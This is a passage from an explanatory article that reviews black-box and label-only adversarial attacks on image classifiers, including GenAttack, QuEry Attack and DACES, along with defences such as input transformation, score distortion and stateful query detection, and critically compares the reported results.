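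Neither limit is the usual 8/255 for comparing defended CIFAR-10 networks, so these success rates can't be compared with published ones. Lapid and colleagues also ran no other attack on the network, so it is unclear whether random search would have done better.

QuEry Attack succeeded on a surprisingly high 93.5 per cent of images at 6/255 against a defended ImageNet network, a WideResNet-50-2. Djilani and colleagues tested what appears to be the same network at 4/255 with AutoAttack, which combines white-box attacks with Square Attack, and it succeeded on only 43 per cent. The looser limit must explain some of the gap, but it would be remarkable if raising the limit by half let a black-box attack succeed twice as often as AutoAttack. Running AutoAttack on the same 200 images at 6/255 would show whether something was wrong with the QuEry Attack result.

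GenAttack also did well against a defended ImageNet network, succeeding 95 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent without the defence, though its median query count roughly doubled. However, the defended network had been trained on adversarial examples made for other networks, which mainly protects against attacks that use substitute networks rather than attacks like GenAttack that query the target directly.

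### Defences that change the image

A service can also alter each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of colour levels (bit-depth reduction) or blurring it. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction can defeat gradient estimation. In ImageNet tests by Alzantot and colleagues, ZOO succeeded on 8 per cent of images against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression, while GenAttack succeeded on 95 and 89 per cent respectively.

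These defences seem to have made QuEry Attack's task easier. The table gives its results for Inception v3 on CIFAR-10 at 6/255.

| Defence | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 428 |
| JPEG compression | 93.5% | 287 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 96.0% | 72 |
| Blurring | 99.0% | 6 |

The larger query budget in the defended tests may have raised the success rates, but it can't explain the lower median query counts. Those are probably lower because blurring and coarser colours also remove detail that the network uses, so the images start closer to a wrong label. With blurring, the median attack needed only the striped starting images.

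Randomness is a greater obstacle. Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on a CIFAR-10 defence called total variance minimisation, which randomly drops half of the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The same image therefore gets different scores each time. They submitted every candidate 32 times and averaged the scores, which reduces the noise by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

GenAttack succeeded on 70 per cent of images with a median of 188,416 queries (5,888 groups of 32), about 234 times its median on the undefended network. This is well above the paper's limit of 100,000 queries for its CIFAR-10 tests, so each group of 32 must count as one query towards that limit. The attack had an L∞ limit of 0.15, three times the undefended one, but an image counted as a success only if the classifier chose the target class three times in a row.

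The defence also reduced the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 80 to 40 per cent, although retraining the network on transformed images can recover some of the loss.

Alzantot and colleagues attribute these results both to GenAttack's use of a population and to its avoidance of gradients. But they compared it only with ZOO, so their tests don't isolate any benefit from the population.

### Searching with labels alone

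When a classifier returns only labels, an attacker can't tell whether a change to the image has lowered the margin. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label usually changes only when an image crosses the boundary between two classes, so the attacker has to search close to that boundary.

Most label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and try to bring it closer to the original. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, use this fitness, where lower is better:

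F(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂ + l(x′).

The penalty l(x′) is zero if the classifier mislabels the candidate and very large if it doesn't. Among misclassified candidates, the one nearest the original has the best fitness, which is what the attacker wants. But if the classifier labels every candidate correctly, they all get the same penalty, and the nearest one still has the best fitness. Selection then moves the population back towards the original image and away from the boundary it needs to cross.

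The DACES attack uses the diagonal version of CMA-ES with 23 candidates. It starts at the original image and samples more and more widely until the classifier mislabels a candidate, then begins normal selection.

DACES also saves queries by classifying only some of its candidates. It can calculate a candidate's distance from the original image without a query, so while the population is far from the boundary, it queries only the candidate nearest the original. If the classifier mislabels that candidate, DACES treats the others as mislabeled too. As the population gets closer to the boundary, DACES queries the few candidates with the most influence on the next generation, and eventually it queries every candidate.

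Duwe and colleagues report that this allows 80 per cent more generations within the same query budget. A version with 21 candidates queried all 21 in 37.8 per cent of generations, about six in 61.6 per cent and one in the remaining 0.6 per cent, an average of about 11.6 queries per generation. A budget of 30,000 queries therefore lasted about 2,575 generations instead of 1,428.

### How DACES compares with other label-only attacks

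Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four other label-only attacks on 200 images per network, with 30,000 queries each. HopSkipJump and CGBA estimate the direction of the boundary from labels, Triangle Attack uses geometry to find closer images, and the (1+1) version of CMA-ES keeps a single parent. The table gives the area under the curve of L2 distance against queries, in thousands. A lower area means the attack reached small changes sooner.

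| Attack | ImageNet, seven networks | CIFAR-100, three convolutional networks | CIFAR-100, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 146 | 21 | 101 |
| HopSkipJump | 186 | 6 | 127 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 255 | 18 | 308 |
| Triangle Attack | 257 | 62 | 157 |
| CGBA | 304 | 25 | 52 |

The abstract claims that DACES had the best average performance on both datasets, but on CIFAR-100 it came third, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, when averaged over all four networks. It had the best average on ImageNet, though CGBA beat it on three of the seven networks. DACES was the best attack on two of the three ImageNet networks that were adversarially trained.

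On the three convolutional CIFAR-100 networks, the (1+1) strategy also did slightly better than DACES, so using a population did not help on small images. DACES did much better than the (1+1) strategy on the transformer, which takes CIFAR-100 images enlarged to 224 pixels wide. The larger input makes the search more like one on ImageNet.

DACES's lead over the (1+1) strategy on ImageNet comes mostly from early in the attack. After 1,000 queries, the median L2 distance averaged about 20 for DACES and 42 for the (1+1) strategy. After 30,000 queries, the averages were 1.58 and 1.76. DACES begins at the original image, while the (1+1) strategy begins with a large random change, so the difference in starting points could account for much of the gap. Duwe and colleagues also tuned DACES automatically but ran the other attacks with their original settings.

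Using a population saved time. DACES averaged 25 seconds per ImageNet image on a GPU, compared with 75 for CGBA and 301 for the (1+1) strategy.

Duwe and colleagues describe their work as the first to test the original CMA-ES with labels alone, but *EvolBA* had already used CMA-ES for label-only attacks in 2024. They didn't compare their method with *EvolBA*, so the results don't show which of the two population-based methods is better.

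These figures cannot be compared directly with the score-based results in earlier sections because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, label-only attacks mainly try to make the change invisible, while score-based attacks try to move an image towards the decision boundary. A fixed distortion limit allows a direct comparison. In tests by Djilani and colleagues on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the label-only attack SignFlip succeeded on about 4 per cent of images, a quarter of Square Attack's rate.

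### Defences that alter the scores

A service can keep returning scores but make them misleading. *Dashed Line Defense*, released in February 2026, changes the gap between the top two scores without changing which class comes first. An image with a smaller reported gap may then be further from being misclassified, so a search guided by the scores often keeps the wrong changes.

The paper tested the defence on ImageNet against Square Attack, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. Under attack, an undefended WideResNet-50 classified only 1.6 per cent of the images correctly. With the defence, it classified 72.3 per cent correctly, and 60.9 per cent against the most effective of several attacks adapted to the defence. Accuracy with an earlier defence of the same type fell from 73.4 to 22.2 per cent when the attack was adapted to it.

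The tests didn't include an evolutionary attack. GenAttack and QuEry Attack also choose parents by their reported scores, so there is no obvious reason they would be unaffected by the defence. Label-only attacks are unaffected because the defence never changes a label.

The defence also distorts the scores for users who rely on them. At the paper's settings, it can reduce a true margin of 5 logits to a reported margin of 0.3. With two classes, that lowers the reported confidence from 99.3 to 57.4 per cent.

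### Monitoring the queries

A query count gives every query equal weight, but some queries can be much riskier for the attacker than others if the service keeps a record of past images. All the attacks described here submit many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users seldom do. Checking for such patterns is called stateful detection, and a service that finds one can ban or investigate the account.

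Checking only for similar images causes false alarms, since a surveillance camera also produces many nearly identical images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore also check how the classifier's scores are related over time. An attacker chooses each image based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to be related in a way that those for a camera's images are not. The service can use its own scores for this check even if it returns only labels, so monitoring also works against label-only attacks.

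Lee and colleagues tested their detection system on SimBA, Square Attack and two label-only attacks. It detected up to 100 per cent of attack sequences, compared with 97 per cent for earlier systems, and wrongly flagged at most 6 per cent of harmless sequences, compared with 42 per cent.

Even a false-positive rate of 6 per cent is high when attacks are rare. If 1,000 out of a million query sequences were attacks, the system could catch them all but would also flag up to 59,940 harmless sequences, or about 60 for every attack. A service that banned every flagged account would lose many ordinary customers, so it would probably need a further check before acting.
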